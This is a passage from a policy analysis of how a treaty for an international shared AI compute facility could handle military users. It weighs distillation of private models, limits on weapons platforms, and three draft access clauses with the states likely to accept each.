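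Keeping the trained model private would help, because the facility could then offer it only through its own servers and close the account of anyone who misused it. But a user can still copy some of a private model's abilities by training a smaller model on its answers (distillation). *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents that describe military researchers doing this with American models. The copies are less capable than the originals, so keeping a model private still gives its developer some time before others match it.

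A facility also cannot recall a model the way a government can remove a foreign radio from a telephone mast. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) notes that someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside other products. The committee is worried about Chinese models in American companies, but the same applies to a model that an army gets from a shared facility.

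One proposed way to avoid judging models by their purpose is to limit weapons platforms instead. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) argues that this is more workable than limiting the models. It points out that military drones mostly use different models from those of the leading AI companies, and that civilian and military models overlap most in research and analysis. This is a good argument for a separate treaty on autonomous weapons, but it is less useful for intelligence work, where there is no weapons platform to limit.

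The other suggestion is to keep armies off commercial models. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) says it may be necessary to insulate military AI from these models, partly because they give attackers new ways into military systems. Armies that agreed would want this separation for their own safety. So far, however, the Pentagon, the French ministry and the Chinese army have all looked to commercial developers, probably because those developers have the best models.

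### Three combinations that could work

No single rule works for all seven applicants, so a treaty would have to combine several rules. No government appears to have taken a position on the three designs below. The judgements about who would accept them are inferences from how states behaved in the earlier cases.

**Civilian work only, with separation**

> The Facility shall do no work for military requirements. It shall admit the civilian part of a mixed organisation only while that part keeps its staff, data, networks and trained models separate from those of the military part.

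This design excludes the defence ministry, the intelligence service and probably the military hospital. It admits the airliner division after an audit, and the university laboratory if it can separate its projects. A cyber-defence agency that did not belong to an army or an intelligence service could use the facility.

Neutral states such as Austria and Ireland would probably accept this rule, as would countries with small armies and few plans for military AI. The United States and China might accept it too if their armies could keep their own clusters, since they would then lose little. China would insist that the audit for AVIC also apply to Boeing. If a global compute cap made the pool the only lawful place for large clusters, both countries would almost certainly refuse.

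This rule would mainly drive away commercial developers. Because the clause covers trained models, a company that sells one model to everyone would have to train a second one for civilian customers only, and few companies would pay for that. Removing the words "and trained models" would bring them back, but it would also let the aircraft maker's civilian staff send their finished model to the fighter team. Neither version would give the facility's staff any information about military computing.

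**Defensive and humanitarian work, under inspection**

> A military user or security agency may use the Facility only for the medical, disaster-relief and network-protection tasks listed in the Annex, and shall open the code, data and results to inspectors from at least two other members.

The military hospital is admitted, and so is the cyber-defence agency if it accepts the inspectors and reports the flaws it finds. The airliner division and the university laboratory apply under the ordinary civilian rules. The intelligence service is excluded because it will not describe its work.

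The clause lists tasks so that nobody has to decide whether a project is "defensive". Members could add air defence to the annex, but they should expect someone to reuse the resulting model for attack.

European governments that agreed to pay for "non-aggressive" space defence would probably accept this design. It should also appeal to small states whose armies have no large cluster, because they would gain the most from access and have fewer secrets to protect. The American and Chinese armies probably wouldn't apply, because an inspector from the other country might read their code, though their governments could still join for the civilian work. India and Pakistan might object to inspections by each other, even if each would like to see the other's work.

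The members give up speed and simplicity. Inspectors need security clearances and technical skill, and some useful work would wait while they argued about whether it fits the annex. The facility could also no longer claim to be purely civilian, which might put off scientists who like working at CERN because it is civilian.

**Open to all members, with forbidden uses**

> Any body that a member sponsors may use the Facility after declaring its work, but no user may use it to develop or run a system that attacks another member's networks, designs weapons of mass destruction, or selects and attacks people without a human decision.

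The defence ministry could now train its targeting model, provided a person decided on each attack. The commercial developer could train a model for everyone. The intelligence service would still have to declare its work. If members allowed its government to declare the work lawful without giving details, each state would again be judging itself, as on the Space Station.

States with large armies that want more compute would find this rule easiest to accept, so France and Britain are likely supporters. The United States might agree to a short list of limits in a treaty it had ratified, even though the Pentagon rejected similar limits from a supplier. China might also agree, since the clause does not mention ownership or military-civil fusion. But countries that fear a larger neighbour would have good reason to stay out, because they would be helping to pay for that neighbour's targeting models.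 Some of them might join if they could withhold their money from military projects, as ESA's neutral members can.

A list of forbidden uses also needs someone to enforce it. The operator would have more power to do so than Meta had with Llama, since it can question users and stop running jobs. It loses that power once a user moves the model to their own computers.

Any of the three designs could add a sentence making the sponsoring government responsible for later misuse by its own users. If an aircraft maker gave its civilian AI model to its fighter-jet team, the other members could reduce the sponsoring country's chip-hours. This would work only for models that stay private. France could hardly be held responsible for a Chinese patent application that names BLOOM, since BigScience had released the model to everyone.
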